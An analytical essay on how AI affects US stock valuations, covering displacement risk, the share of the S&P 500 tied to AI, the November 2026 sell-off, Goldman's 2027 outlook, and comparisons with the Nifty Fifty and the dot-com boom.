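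In a later version, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, expressed the effect as a simple subtraction:

growth of existing firms' dividends = growth of all dividends − displacement

Displacement here is the rate at which new firms take over output from old ones. Dividends on a fixed holding of the S&P 500 had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than total US dividends, mostly because index investors must keep selling old shares to buy shares in newcomers. After thirty years, a gap of that size leaves the holder's dividends 45% lower than if they had kept pace.

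The subtraction matters for terminal value because an index is worth only the future payouts of the companies already in it. Suppose total payouts grow by 7% a year and displacement subtracts two percentage points, leaving the 5% growth used in the earlier examples. If AI raises total growth to 8% but displacement to 3.5 points, existing companies' payouts grow by only 4.5%. With an 8% discount rate, the index falls by 14% even though the economy's total payouts are growing faster.

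Gârleanu and colleagues estimated, imprecisely, that displacement risk accounted for about a third of the extra return on US shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012. Newcomers to the S&P 500 are an imperfect measure of displacement because investors could already own shares in some of them before they joined the index, but the results were similar for all listed US companies.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applied the theory to AI. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving that investor 25% poorer. Investors cannot buy the founders' private stakes, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. A 1% yearly chance of the leap is enough to give AI shares roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. Most of that premium would disappear if investors could buy the private stakes,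 so listings such as Anthropic's should reduce it. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper as an experiment and notes in the preface that one of its other results is wrong as stated.

Share prices so far do not clearly fit displacement theory, which predicts that shares that gain from innovation should earn less because they act as insurance. Borri and colleagues measured growth in AI use from records of 380 trillion tokens processed between January 2024 and April 2026, then checked which companies' shares tended to rise with it. The most exposed fifth of companies later outperformed the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week.

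However, 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, far too much to be a normal reward for risk. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may instead have been revising their views about which companies AI would help or displace. The gap was wider around major model releases, which fits that explanation, but more than half of it remained when they left out those weeks. The gap is also a difference between two groups of companies, so it could be just as wide if AI had only moved profits from one group to the other.

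## How much of the index depends on AI

In April 2026 Goldman estimated that AI-linked stocks made up nearly 45% of the S&P 500, up from about 25% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Suresh (2026), in *AI Trade Risk*, reported the figure on 24 April, three days before Hammond's note on terminal value. Hammond's team was concerned with companies whose profits AI might take away, but the 45% consists mostly of companies that sell AI or the equipment to run it. These companies would suffer if AI earned less than investors expect.

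The AI-linked group was worth a third as much as the rest of the index in 2022 and about four fifths as much in 2026.

### What counts as AI-linked

investingLive describes the group as chip makers, cloud infrastructure providers and large internet platforms. Each company counts in full, even one like Amazon that also earns money from shopping.

The result depends mostly on a few very large companies. By Suresh's figures, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta and Tesla together made up 37% of the S&P 500 in April. Apple and Tesla accounted for 8.4 percentage points of that, although Apple mainly sells phones and Tesla mainly sells cars. Leaving those two out would lower Goldman's 45% to less than 37%.

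JPMorgan estimated 44% using a list of 30 stocks. The agreement between the two banks is weaker evidence than it seems, because any list that includes those eight companies starts at about 37%. The banks could disagree about most of the smaller companies and still be within a point of each other.

Other definitions give very different results. Goldman's asset management arm, separate from its research division, attributed about 70% of the index's value to companies that build AI or use it to improve their business, according to 聯合新聞網's *高盛資產管理發布2027年投資展望 AI投資轉向精準配置*. Six AI service providers made up about 17%.

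| What the analysts counted | Share of the S&P 500's value | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Six providers of AI services | about 17% | Goldman's asset managers |
| 30 AI stocks | 44% | JPMorgan |
| AI-linked stocks | nearly 45% | Goldman's research division |
| Companies that build AI or use it | about 70% | Goldman's asset managers |

The 70% figure is too broad to measure the risk of an AI slump. A retailer that uses AI to manage its inventory may gain when AI gets cheaper, even if the companies selling it lose money.

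In February, Goldman began offering clients a version of the S&P 500 without AI-linked stocks. This ex-AI index had risen 32% over three years, compared with 76% for the full S&P 500, according to Fintool's *Goldman Sachs Launches AI-Free Index as Tech Concentration Hits Record High* (2026), an article written by an AI agent.

Those two returns provide a check on the 45%. Suppose the S&P 500 was worth $100 at the start and $176 at the end. If 45% of the final value was AI-linked, the other companies were worth $97 at the end. They had grown by 32%, so they were worth $73 at the start, which leaves $27 for the AI-linked stocks. That starting share of 27% is close to Goldman's 25% for late 2022. The AI-linked stocks would have roughly tripled, from $27 to $79.

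The figures are consistent, but they all depend on lists that analysts drew up after the boom began. Analysts are more likely to call a company AI-linked once its shares have risen on demand for AI, so the gap between the two groups is larger than an investor could have captured in 2022. New members can also raise the percentage. The data-centre equipment suppliers Vertiv, Lumentum and Coherent joined the S&P 500 in March 2026.

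The ex-AI index does not protect investors from AI disruption. It holds what Goldman calls "old economy" companies, and some businesses of that kind, such as insurance brokers, lost value in February because investors feared AI would replace them.

### A few companies or a single theme

An index can depend heavily on a few companies without depending on one theme. Suppose ten companies in ten unrelated industries make up 45% of an index, with equal weights. If one industry collapses and its company loses 40%, the index falls by 1.8%. Now suppose a hundred smaller companies that all sell to AI data centres make up the same 45%. If data-centre spending collapses and each company loses 40%, the index falls by 18%. Limiting the weight of each company would not have helped, because none made up more than half a percent of the index.

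The S&P 500 has both kinds of concentration. Its ten largest companies made up 36.5% of its value at the end of March, according to *Exploring Investors’ Concerns About Equity Market Concentration* by Alford, Azoulay and Schmidt (2026), who work for Goldman's asset management arm. They compared the index's volatility with and without its ten largest companies, using five-year periods. Including them raised volatility by an average of just under 1% over three decades, for example from 15% to 15.15%, but lowered it in the past few years.

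Size alone has therefore not made the index less stable. Alford and colleagues worried more that one event, such as a new regulation or a sudden loss of enthusiasm for technology, could hit many of the largest companies at once because their businesses are similar. Five-year averages are a poor guide to that risk because an investment theme can do well for years before it fails.

In May, Snider's team called the S&P 500 "one big trade". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* that technology had produced 85% of the index's 10% return for the year. Nvidia, which made up 9% of the index's value, had produced 20% of the return. The index was setting records, but the median stock in it was 13% below its high of the past year.

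Earnings forecasts had risen just as unevenly. Analysts had raised their 2027 earnings-per-share forecasts by 8% since January, but forecasts excluding AI infrastructure and energy companies had hardly changed.

Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, Michael Wilson, thought the market was healthier than that, because the median company's earnings were growing by 16%, twice the average of the previous four quarters. Both observations can be correct, because Wilson was describing how fast profits were growing and Snider's team was describing how far analysts had raised their forecasts. Most companies were doing well, as analysts had expected in January, and the increases in their forecasts since then had come from AI and energy.

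### AI-linked debt

Owning bonds as well as shares spreads the risk less than it used to. According to Suresh, the market newsletter The Kobeissi Letter put AI-linked debt at a record 15.4% of US investment-grade debt, or $1.4 trillion, making AI the largest sector in that market.

The Kobeissi Letter also noted that this debt had nearly doubled since 2020. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so the total probably includes all the debt of companies that investors now associate with AI, whatever they borrowed it for. New borrowing is more closely tied to the current boom. According to Lichtenberg, AI companies issued roughly half of new investment-grade bonds in May. Goldman's asset managers expect AI-related borrowing in public markets to rise from about $460 billion in 2026 to more than $600 billion in 2027.

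They also expect the largest cloud companies to spend about 115% of the cash their operations produce. A company with $100 billion of operating cash that spends $115 billion on data centres has to find at least $15 billion elsewhere. If lenders refuse, it has to cut its spending by 13% or draw on its savings. AI suppliers' sales therefore depend partly on the bond market, and trouble there could lower their share prices.

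Goldman's credit analysts classed nearly 11% of high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, as at risk of AI disruption, but less than 4% of investment-grade bonds. Investors in investment-grade bonds therefore seem to have more to fear from disappointing AI spending than from AI replacing the companies they lend to.

### Why the index can lose either way

Disruption hurts software firms if AI works well, while over-investment hurts chip makers and hyperscalers if AI disappoints. These risks might cancel out in an index that contains both groups.

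Gains and losses among AI suppliers and the companies AI threatens offset each other only slightly, because the suppliers have a much larger weight in the index and both groups lose if AI works well but is very cheap. The table uses invented figures for an index worth $100.

| Outcome | AI suppliers | Companies AI could displace | Other companies | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | $45 | $10 | $45 | $100 |
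| AI works and its suppliers profit | $54 | $6 | $45 | $105 |
| AI disappoints | $27 | $12 | $45 | $84 |
| AI works but is very cheap | $32 | $6 | $50 | $88 |

If AI disappoints, threatened companies gain $2 and AI suppliers lose $18. If AI is very cheap, companies that use it gain $5, while threatened companies and AI suppliers lose a combined $17.

The Swiss bank UBS included a similar scenario in its outlook for 2027, an "AI bust" in which AI capacity grows faster than demand, prices weaken, and the cloud companies cut their spending. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500 Could Hit 8,200 By End Of 2027, Says UBS* reports that this would take the S&P 500 to 5,500, about 25% below its close on 4 December. UBS estimated that the AI industry needs at least $1.5 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to earn an adequate return.

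Some companies face both dangers. Microsoft sells subscriptions to office software that AI agents could make less valuable, and it spends heavily on data centres. Ma (2026), in *Stock market correction?*, quotes a UBS warning that "cannibalization, financing, and execution risks around AI have increased". Cannibalization occurs when a company's new product takes sales from its older ones.

In September 2025, Hammond's team estimated that an extreme cut in AI spending could lower the S&P 500's valuation multiple by 15% to 20% (Edwards, 2025, *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple*).

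Share prices would fall further than the multiple, because companies would also earn less. If the multiple dropped by 20% and expected earnings by 10%, prices would drop by 28%.

AI spending accelerated, although analysts had expected it to slow sharply in late 2025 and 2026. Goldman Sachs reported that by May 2026 analysts expected the largest hyperscalers to invest $754 billion that year, 83% more than in 2025. Snider noted that analysts had underestimated AI spending three years in a row. Each increase also made chip makers more dependent on this spending.

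### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares were already falling before the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, peaked on 6 October. By 2 November it had fallen more than 10%, which investors call a correction. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about the cost of data centres and how soon they would pay off. Alphabet's shares had just suffered their worst day ever after the company reported weak advertising and search revenue. Shares in the chip maker Intel and the software firm ServiceNow had also plunged in the same weeks.

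Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and the next day US shares had their best day in three months. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353.73, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices 17.3%. According to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, investors thought the election made it more likely that governments would force pauses in data-centre construction. They were also worried about the increased cost of borrowing for such projects.

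A rise in interest rates can't explain that day's fall, because the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped from 4.90% to 4.84%. Investors must have expected less profit from AI or wanted more return for the risk.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned, though he later returned. In mid-November the company traded at about 11.7 times its expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2012, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 rising to 8,700 next year*. Huang's departure illustrates the risk of concentration in one company, since investors could learn little from it about demand for AI.

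The S&P 500 had recovered to 7,592.40 by 12 November, but the following week was its worst since the early days of the Covid-19 pandemic. It ended that week near 6,900, more than 10% below its record. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 briefly fell more than 20% below its October peak, the usual threshold for a bear market. It closed that day 17% below the peak, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*.

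Chip makers caused most of the S&P 500's fall between early October and mid-November. Citigroup calculated that the index lost 11% while semiconductor shares lost around 40%, which cut their weight in the index from about 20% to 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Citi sets S&P 500 target at 8,300 for 2027*. Of every $100 in the index at the start, about $20 was in chip shares, which lost about $8. The other $80 lost about $3, or 4%.

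The sell-off was therefore much narrower than one might expect from Goldman's 45%. If every AI-linked stock had fallen as far as the chip makers, the index would have lost 18% from those stocks alone. Investors lost confidence mainly in companies that sell data-centre equipment, and much less in the wider group of companies associated with AI.

### What the lower multiple implies

The S&P 500's forward P/E was about 17.7 in mid-November, down about 23% from a recent high of more than 23. By Goldman's rule of a 15% loss for each percentage-point drop in long-term growth, that decline would correspond to a drop of roughly 1.6 points in expected growth, though investors probably did not lower their expectations by that much.

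The multiple had already dropped to 19 by early autumn, before the sell-off, so only about a quarter of the decline came in October and November.

Higher interest rates could explain much of the decline. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) quotes the French bank Société Générale, which blamed a one-percentage-point rise in ten-year US bond yields, a 7% stronger dollar and a 50% higher oil price. In the earlier example, a one-point rise in the discount rate cut the price by 25%, which is more than the fall in the multiple. But investors may not raise their required return by as much as bond yields rise.

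Chip makers also pull the average down. If all of them traded at Nvidia's multiple of 11.7 and made up 14% of the index, the rest of the S&P 500 would have a multiple of about 19. Investors usually pay a multiple as low as Nvidia's when they think the earnings will not last. A chip maker whose profits fall back to normal in 2029 would be worth less than its current earnings suggest, even if its growth after 2036 stayed the same.

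The multiple is also uncertain. Reuters put it at 18.5 on 12 November, and 金融界 reported 17.7 a few days later, when the index was at almost the same level. The two figures must therefore use different earnings forecasts, about $410 and $428 a share. Under Goldman's rule, a gap of that size corresponds to about 0.3 points of long-term growth.

Ro thought strategists sounded reluctant in their outlooks for 2027, probably because earnings forecasts pointed to an improving outlook and valuations to a worsening one.

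### Goldman's outlook for 2027

Goldman treated the lower valuations as an opportunity. In mid-November, Oppenheimer's team forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,700 within 12 months, with larger swings than in recent years. The bank had already given that target in September, according to *Neue Prognose* (Regnat, 2026). Because Goldman kept the target while prices fell, the implied gain grew from 11% at the October record to 19% on 4 December.

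*Aktienmarkt 2027*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, reports two of Goldman's reasons. Technology shares worldwide were cheaper relative to earnings than about 80% of the time over the past 20 years, and the bank expected inflation and bond yields to fall. Goldman was more optimistic than most of the 42 strategists and investors surveyed by Reuters, whose median forecast for the end of 2027 was 8,150, according to Globes' *42 אנליסטים מעריכים*.

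Reports of Goldman's earnings forecasts differ. Reuters reports that growth will slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027. 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026) gives 32% and 16%, while its *高盛：美股AI行情进入新阶段，2027年AI资本开支扩张放缓* (2026) gives about 30% and 18%. Starting from earnings of $275 a share in 2025, all three forecasts imply $415 to $422 in 2027, so they differ mainly in how much of the growth comes in 2026.

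Goldman expects AI spending to keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. That is enough to slow earnings growth, because chip makers' sales depend on how much their customers spend each year. If hyperscalers spend $100 billion one year and $180 billion in each of the next two, chip makers' sales jump by 80% and then stop growing, even though spending remains at a record.

The cost reduces hyperscalers' own profits later, because accounting rules let them spread the price of equipment over the years they use it, as a yearly expense called depreciation. A company that spends $100 billion a year on servers that last five years records an expense of $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $100 billion by the fifth. The expense reduces its profits by more each year over those five years, even though its spending has not changed.

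Goldman estimated that hyperscaler spending would add 12 percentage points to the S&P 500's earnings growth in 2026 and 9 points in 2027. If that spending stopped growing and the 9 points disappeared, 2027 earnings growth would fall from 16% to 7%, and earnings would be about $388 a share instead of $421, or 8% lower. Snider warned in September that falling chip prices could cause a similar loss, cutting the index's earnings by about 10%, as 金融界's *高盛策略师警告，AI投资热对美股盈利推动明年将逐步减弱，2026年标普500近半数利润增长源于此* (2026) reported.

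In both cases the direct loss of earnings is moderate. The larger danger is that investors would also lower the multiple, as Hammond's team warned in 2025.

Snider called a worse outlook for 2028 earnings the biggest risk to shares in 2027, according to Globes. By late 2027 investors will be valuing the index mainly on its 2028 earnings, which he forecast in September at $460 a share. The target of 8,700 is about 19 times that forecast. If the forecast dropped by 10% and the multiple stayed at 17.7, the S&P 500 would be worth about 7,330, almost exactly its level in early December.

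UBS expects global AI investment to rise by 40% in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, but by only 7% in 2028, so 2028 could be the difficult year.

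## The comparisons with the Nifty Fifty and the dot-com boom

The Nifty Fifty were about 50 large US growth companies, such as IBM, Kodak and Coca-Cola, whose shares investors bought at very high multiples in the early 1970s and expected never to sell. In its outlook for 2026, JPMorgan compared the index weight of AI stocks with that of the Nifty Fifty. GMT8 Press reported that JPMorgan's group of 30 AI stocks had grown from 26% of the S&P 500 in November 2022 to 44%, and that concentration now exceeded its peak in the Nifty Fifty era. Benzinga's *The S&P 500 Is More Concentrated Than The Nifty Fifty* (2025) also attributes this finding to JPMorgan, but gives no percentage for the Nifty Fifty.

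Goldman's figures support JPMorgan on concentration, although Goldman used the comparison mainly to argue that AI stocks were not in a bubble. *25 Years on; Lessons from the bursting of the technology bubble* (Oppenheimer, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared the seven leading companies of each period. The seven for 2025 are the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla).

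| Seven leading companies | January 1973 | March 2000 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of market value | 19.9% | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| P/E | 34.3 | 52.0 | 23.0 |
| Earnings used for the P/E | past year | two years ahead | two years ahead |
| Net profit margin | not given | 16% | 28% |
| Return on equity | not given | 28% | 44% |

The P/E for 1973 uses past earnings, so it is not comparable with the other two. If investors in 1973 expected the leaders' earnings to grow by 15% a year, the P/E on earnings two years ahead was about 26, only slightly above the 2025 figure. The profit comparison also makes the present look better, because the 2025 figures are forecasts for the coming year while the 2000 figures are past results.

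Some at Goldman thought concentration had reached a record, but Lichtenberg reported in May 2026 that the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei considered it still below dot-com levels. Chase (2026) put the ten largest companies at 38% of the S&P 500 in July, about ten percentage points above the dot-com leaders' share. Mei may have been measuring something other than index weights, since he also discussed how many stocks were taking part in the rally.

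Benzinga's article distinguishes today's leaders from the Nifty Fifty by saying that today's have strong margins and reliable cash flows. But the Nifty Fifty were excellent businesses too. Berkin and Lakshmanan, of the fund manager Bridgeway, found that the companies' earnings grew by more than 22% a year over the five years to 1972, compared with 4% for the S&P 500. Their return on equity was also above 22%.

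### The fall of 1973 and 1974

At the end of 1972, the Nifty Fifty traded at an average of 41.9 times earnings, compared with 18.9 for the S&P 500, according to The Investments Blog's *Nifty Fifty* (2012). Berkin and Lakshmanan put the Nifty Fifty average at about 43, while Hirschey's *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)* (2001) put it at 37.3. The estimates can differ because nobody drew up an official list of the stocks.

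The S&P 500 lost more than 14% in 1973 and 26% in 1974. The Nifty Fifty shares in Berkin and Lakshmanan's study lost more than 19% and then 38%, about half their value in two years. They also recovered more slowly, averaging −4.4% a year from 1973 to 1977, while the index averaged 2.5%. The companies' earnings still tended to grow faster than the market's.

The larger fall could have happened without investors losing faith in the companies' growth, because inflation and interest rates rose in those years, and a higher discount rate lowers the value of expensive shares more. Suppose all companies paid out half their earnings and investors required an 8% return. At the multiples of 1972, the terminal share would have been about 89% for the Nifty Fifty and 78% for the S&P 500. If the required return then rose to 9%, the Nifty Fifty would have fallen 46% and the index 27%, with no change in expected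 growth.

### Whether the 1972 prices were too high

The finance professor Jeremy Siegel later asked whether a mania had pushed the Nifty Fifty's shares too high in 1972, or whether the prices had been about right and investors had lost confidence for no good reason. Real Investment Advice's *Are The Magnificent Seven In A Bubble?* quotes his 1998 conclusion that the second explanation was much closer to the truth.

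Siegel found that the Nifty Fifty lagged the S&P 500 by only 0.5% a year between the end of 1972 and August 1998, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. An investor who paid 12% less, or about 37 times earnings, would have matched the index. The companies' earnings grew about three percentage points a year faster than the market's. Over nearly 26 years, that roughly doubled their earnings relative to the market, which is close to the premium investors had paid.

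The average combines large errors in both directions. Siegel calculated a "warranted" P/E for each company, the multiple an investor should have paid in 1972 knowing how its earnings would grow. Philip Morris traded at 24 times earnings and was worth 68.5 times. Every technology company on the list lagged the index, including IBM, Xerox and Polaroid, according to InternetNews' *Lessons Of History*. Polaroid had traded at more than 90 times earnings.

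Shares with P/Es above 30 tended to lag the S&P 500 over the next 25 years, and those below 30 generally beat it. Yet Wharton Magazine's *Do Growth Stocks Ultimately Justify Their Price?* quotes Siegel himself as telling investors not to fear large growth companies at 30 or more times earnings. The technology companies all had high P/Es, so the record cannot show whether they disappointed because of their industry or their price.

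Jeff Fesenmaier and Gary Smith challenged Siegel's choice of companies in 2002. Siegel had used a list from the bank Morgan Guaranty, which included many shares with fairly ordinary P/Es. Fesenmaier and Smith added a list from the broker Kidder Peabody. According to Ted's investment forum post *Michael Batnick The Nifty Fifty*, this list contained the 50 shares with the highest P/Es on the New York Stock Exchange. In Berkin and Lakshmanan's summary of the results, the shares on each list lagged the S&P 500 somewhat over 29 years. The 24 shares on both lists lagged it by more, and the shares with the highest P/Es did worst.

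Siegel's list is a better test of whether good companies can justify a high price on average, while Kidder Peabody's is a better test of buying whatever is most expensive. Siegel's data also stop in the middle of the late 1990s boom, whereas the other study's 29-year period from 1972 ends after the dot-com crash.

Research on a wider range of companies is less favourable to growth investors than Siegel was. CXO Advisory summarises a study of "clairvoyant value", which is what a share would have been worth to someone who knew its future. Investors were good at identifying the companies that would grow, but paid about twice the premium that the growth justified. For example, if the market traded at 20 times earnings and a growth company at 40, the company's later growth would have justified a price of about 30 times earnings.

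For investors paying for distant growth, the Nifty Fifty are therefore a warning about price more than about forecasting. Buyers of the Nifty Fifty mostly picked companies that did grow faster than the market, but they still lost half their money in two years. In 1974 they also could not tell whether the old price or the new one was wrong, and Siegel needed another 25 years of data to form a view.

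### The dot-com boom and Goldman's 75%

Reuters reported that Hammond's April note cited the dot-com boom as a precedent. Investors in the late 1990s bid up technology shares as businesses began to use the internet commercially. The Nasdaq index rose fivefold between 1995 and 2000, lost 34% within a month of its March 2000 peak, and had fallen by nearly 80% by October 2002. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite a study that found share-price bubbles around 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000.

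A 25-year high in April 2026 goes back only to the spring of 2001, a year after the dot-com peak, so Goldman's terminal share may have been higher in March 2000. Dividends suggest the share was similar in the two periods. *Expected Stock Returns in Bullish Times* (Estrada, 2025) gives the S&P 500's dividend yield as 1.2% at the end of 1999 and 1.3% in June 2025. With an 8% discount rate, both yields imply a terminal share of about 89%, not counting buybacks. The index's P/E on past earnings was also similar, at 29.7 and 27.0.

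But investors could have arrived at those prices with different beliefs. Ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 6% at the end of 1999 and a little over 4% in June 2025. If investors wanted the same extra return for risk on both dates, they must have expected payouts to grow about two percentage points a year faster in 1999. Or they may have accepted a smaller extra return in 1999. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI stocks aren't in a bubble* (2023) supports the first explanation, since it puts expected long-term growth for US technology companies in 2023 well below the rates implied in the late 1990s.

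Estrada also explains the poor returns of people who bought at the end of 1999. A share index's yearly return is roughly its dividend yield, plus the growth of its earnings, plus the change in its P/E. At the historical growth rate of 3.8% and with an unchanged P/E, buyers could have expected about 5% a year. They got −0.7% a year over the next decade. Earnings grew by only 0.6% a year, and the P/E fell from 29.7 to 21.8, which took another three percentage points a year off returns. Slower growth and the lower P/E reduced returns about equally, although the decade ended just after the financial crisis, when earnings were depressed.

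### Multiples and profits in 2000 and 2026

Technology shares traded at about 25 times expected earnings in May 2026, compared with 58 times at the 2000 peak, according to figures from Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial that Lichtenberg reported. Some published figures for 2000 are far higher, such as the P/E of 200 that Oppenheimer and colleagues give for the Nasdaq, but companies with losses can greatly inflate such averages. If two companies are each worth $100, and one earns $5 while the other loses $4, their combined P/E is 200, although the profitable company's is only 20.

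The difference in profits is just as large. In March 2000 the S&P 500 traded at about 25 times expected earnings, so technology companies supplied only about 4% of the index's expected earnings for every 10% of its value. In the spring of 2026, when the index traded at about 21 times earnings, they supplied more than 8%.

Lichtenberg reported that in 2026 the ten largest companies still made up a larger share of the index's value (41%) than of its profits (34%). Investors were paying about 35% more for a dollar of profit at those companies than at the other 490 or so. That premium is modest compared with 1972, when the Nifty Fifty's average P/E was more than twice the market's.

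The 1990s boom was also much faster. By Buchbinder's figures, the Nasdaq 100 rose 1,090% between August 1995, when the web browser company Netscape went public, and the peak in March 2000. It rose about 140% between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Those gains work out to about 71% a year and 28% a year.

Heavy investment is a closer parallel. In the late 1990s many investors considered telephone companies a safe way to profit from the internet, because the companies had steady earnings and owned the networks. US companies expanded their fibre-optic networks from one million miles of cable in 1996 to ten million in 2000, borrowing much of the money. Competition and excess capacity then kept returns far below what investors had expected.

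Goldman Sachs' *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (October 2025) argued that AI was different because established companies were paying for most of the spending out of their own cash flow. That difference has since narrowed. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI Bubble Burst Is The Headline, But Not In The Fundamentals* that the five largest hyperscalers have committed close to $1 trillion to future data-centre leases, about two thirds of it off their balance sheets.

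### Cisco's 25-year wait

Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was the second most valuable technology company in March 2000. It traded at 101.7 times the earnings expected two years ahead. Investors were right that the internet would greatly increase demand for Cisco's products. The company's annual revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025, from about $19 billion to $57 billion, and its profit nearly quadrupled.

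Cisco's share price did not regain its March 2000 high until December 2025, as Mint's *Has the AI bubble already burst?* (2026) notes. If a company's P/E falls from 100 to 20, its earnings have to rise fivefold to keep the share price where it was, which takes about 24 years at 7% annual growth. Cisco has paid dividends since 2011, but US consumer prices rose by about 90% between 2000 and 2025, so the recovered share price bought only about half as much as it had in 2000.

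Among the leaders of 2000, Nortel was a worse investment than Cisco. The Canadian equipment maker, which traded at 86.4 times expected earnings, went bankrupt in 2009.

### The falls of 2000 and 2026 compared

By late November 2026, shares in several technology companies that survived the dot-com crash had again suffered similar losses. In a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint, James Mackintosh measured each fall from the year's high.

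| Company | Fall by the end of 2000 | Fall by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average | 52% | 51% |

In 2000 the S&P 500 had fallen almost 15% from its high, and in 2026 it had fallen 12%. In both years investors moved money into shares they considered safer, which limited the index's losses. Mackintosh picked the companies in the averages because they are well known and still exist, so the averages are a poor guide to technology shares in general.

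Roberts thinks the resemblance is misleading because profits were rising in 2026. Between 30 September and 19 November, the S&P 500 fell 6.2% while its forecast earnings for the next twelve months rose 4.4%. He notes that earnings fell along with prices in six major busts since 1980. But he is comparing seven weeks of 2026 with complete busts, some of which lasted years. US company earnings did not fall sharply until 2001, well after technology shares had peaked.

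The economy may matter more than the profit forecasts. A recession followed the crash of 2000 and brought a second deep sell-off in 2001. Cisco's shares, already down by half, halved again in three months. In late 2026 the US economy was growing quickly, and a model from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the chance of a recession at 12.4%. But fast growth makes interest-rate rises more likely, and Roberts blames such rises for ending earlier bubbles.

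### Whether a high terminal share predicted the falls

High valuations in 1972 and 1999 were a useful sign of poor long-run returns, but not of when prices would fall. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the peak. The S&P 500's P/E was 31.6 at the end of 1998, higher than a year later. Someone who sold then missed a rise of about 20% in 1999, but the index was lower at the end of 2009 than when they sold.

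In both cases a high terminal share probably made the fall worse without starting it. Rising inflation, higher interest rates and a recession hurt nearly all US shares in 1973 and 1974, especially those that depended most on distant profits. The dot-com crash fits this pattern somewhat better, because technology shares had been much more expensive than the market and fell much further.

The events of 2026 fit these comparisons less well. After Goldman's April estimate, the S&P 500 rose another 9% to its October record. Chip makers then led the fall, although their multiples were not extreme. Unless forecasts changed a great deal, Nvidia's 48% fall and mid-November multiple of 11.7 suggest that it traded at about 22 times expected earnings at its high, less than half the multiple of the 2000 leaders.

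In *Korrektur dürfte zu Ende sein* (2026), Eckhard Schulte of the fund manager MainSky attributes about half of the fall in the S&P 500's valuation multiple since August to higher and more volatile interest rates, and the rest to doubts about profit growth from 2028 onwards. He notes that the large technology and cloud companies traded at about 18 times expected earnings in late November, barely above the market's 17.5, while makers of everyday consumer goods traded at 24 times. Schulte was recommending technology shares, but by his figures investors had almost stopped paying extra for the AI leaders' growth, whereas in 1972 and at the dot-com peak they were still paying a premium for growth.

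Some of the fall in P/E ratios may reflect the profit boom. Estrada found that since 1872 the P/E of US shares has tended to fall in years when earnings grew quickly, with a correlation of −0.67. In the third quarter of 2026, earnings at S&P 500 companies were 33.6% higher than a year earlier, according to Head Topics' *S&P 500 November Performance and Analyst Targets* (2026).

The larger risk may therefore be in the earnings. In August, Oppenheimer's team argued that technology investors had more to fear from unsustainable earnings growth than from high multiples, according to the Investing.com article *Goldman*. A low P/E offers little protection if the earnings behind it are temporary.

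## What Goldman advised companies to do

In their April note, Goldman's strategists urged company managers to say more about the long-term outlook. According to GMT Eight, the subjects were the size of the market a company could eventually sell to, its growth and its profitability. The strategists accepted that forecasts for many years ahead would be uncertain. They also suggested that companies show confidence through accelerated share repurchases (ASRs), in which a company quickly buys back a large block of its own shares through a bank.

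About 25 companies in the S&P 500, or 5%, already discussed financial measures more than five years ahead. Most were utilities and property companies.

### Why utilities and property companies can look further ahead

A regulated utility can forecast its profit from its building plans. Regulators typically let it charge enough to earn a set return on the money its shareholders have put into power lines and other equipment. If that return is 10% and shareholders have $10 billion invested, the utility earns about $1 billion a year. If regulators let it expand the investment by 6% a year, it will be earning about $1.8 billion a year after ten years. Regulators may cut the return, but a rival can't easily build a second grid. Property companies have a similar advantage when tenants sign leases of ten years or more that specify the rent.

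Software contracts are much shorter. At the end of October, Salesforce had $65.3 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, equal to about 17 months of sales. ServiceNow had $29.7 billion at the end of September, or about 22 months of sales. Beyond these contracts, both companies depend on renewals and new customers, which investors think AI might take away. The companies whose terminal values are most in doubt therefore have the least firm information to give investors about those values.

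### Whether talk can change a terminal value

Suppose half of all software firms are safe from AI and worth $100 a share, while the other half are threatened and worth $60. Investors can't tell them apart, so they pay $80 for each. If investors paid $100 for any firm that published a confident ten-year plan, the threatened firms would publish one too. Investors know this, so they still pay $80 when firms publish plans.

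A plan is more persuasive if investors can check its progress. A software firm could publish the percentage of revenue from each year's new customers that it retains in later years, or set yearly targets leading to a long-term one. Investors would still have to wait for the results, and good ones in 2028 would only partly ease doubts about the 2040s.

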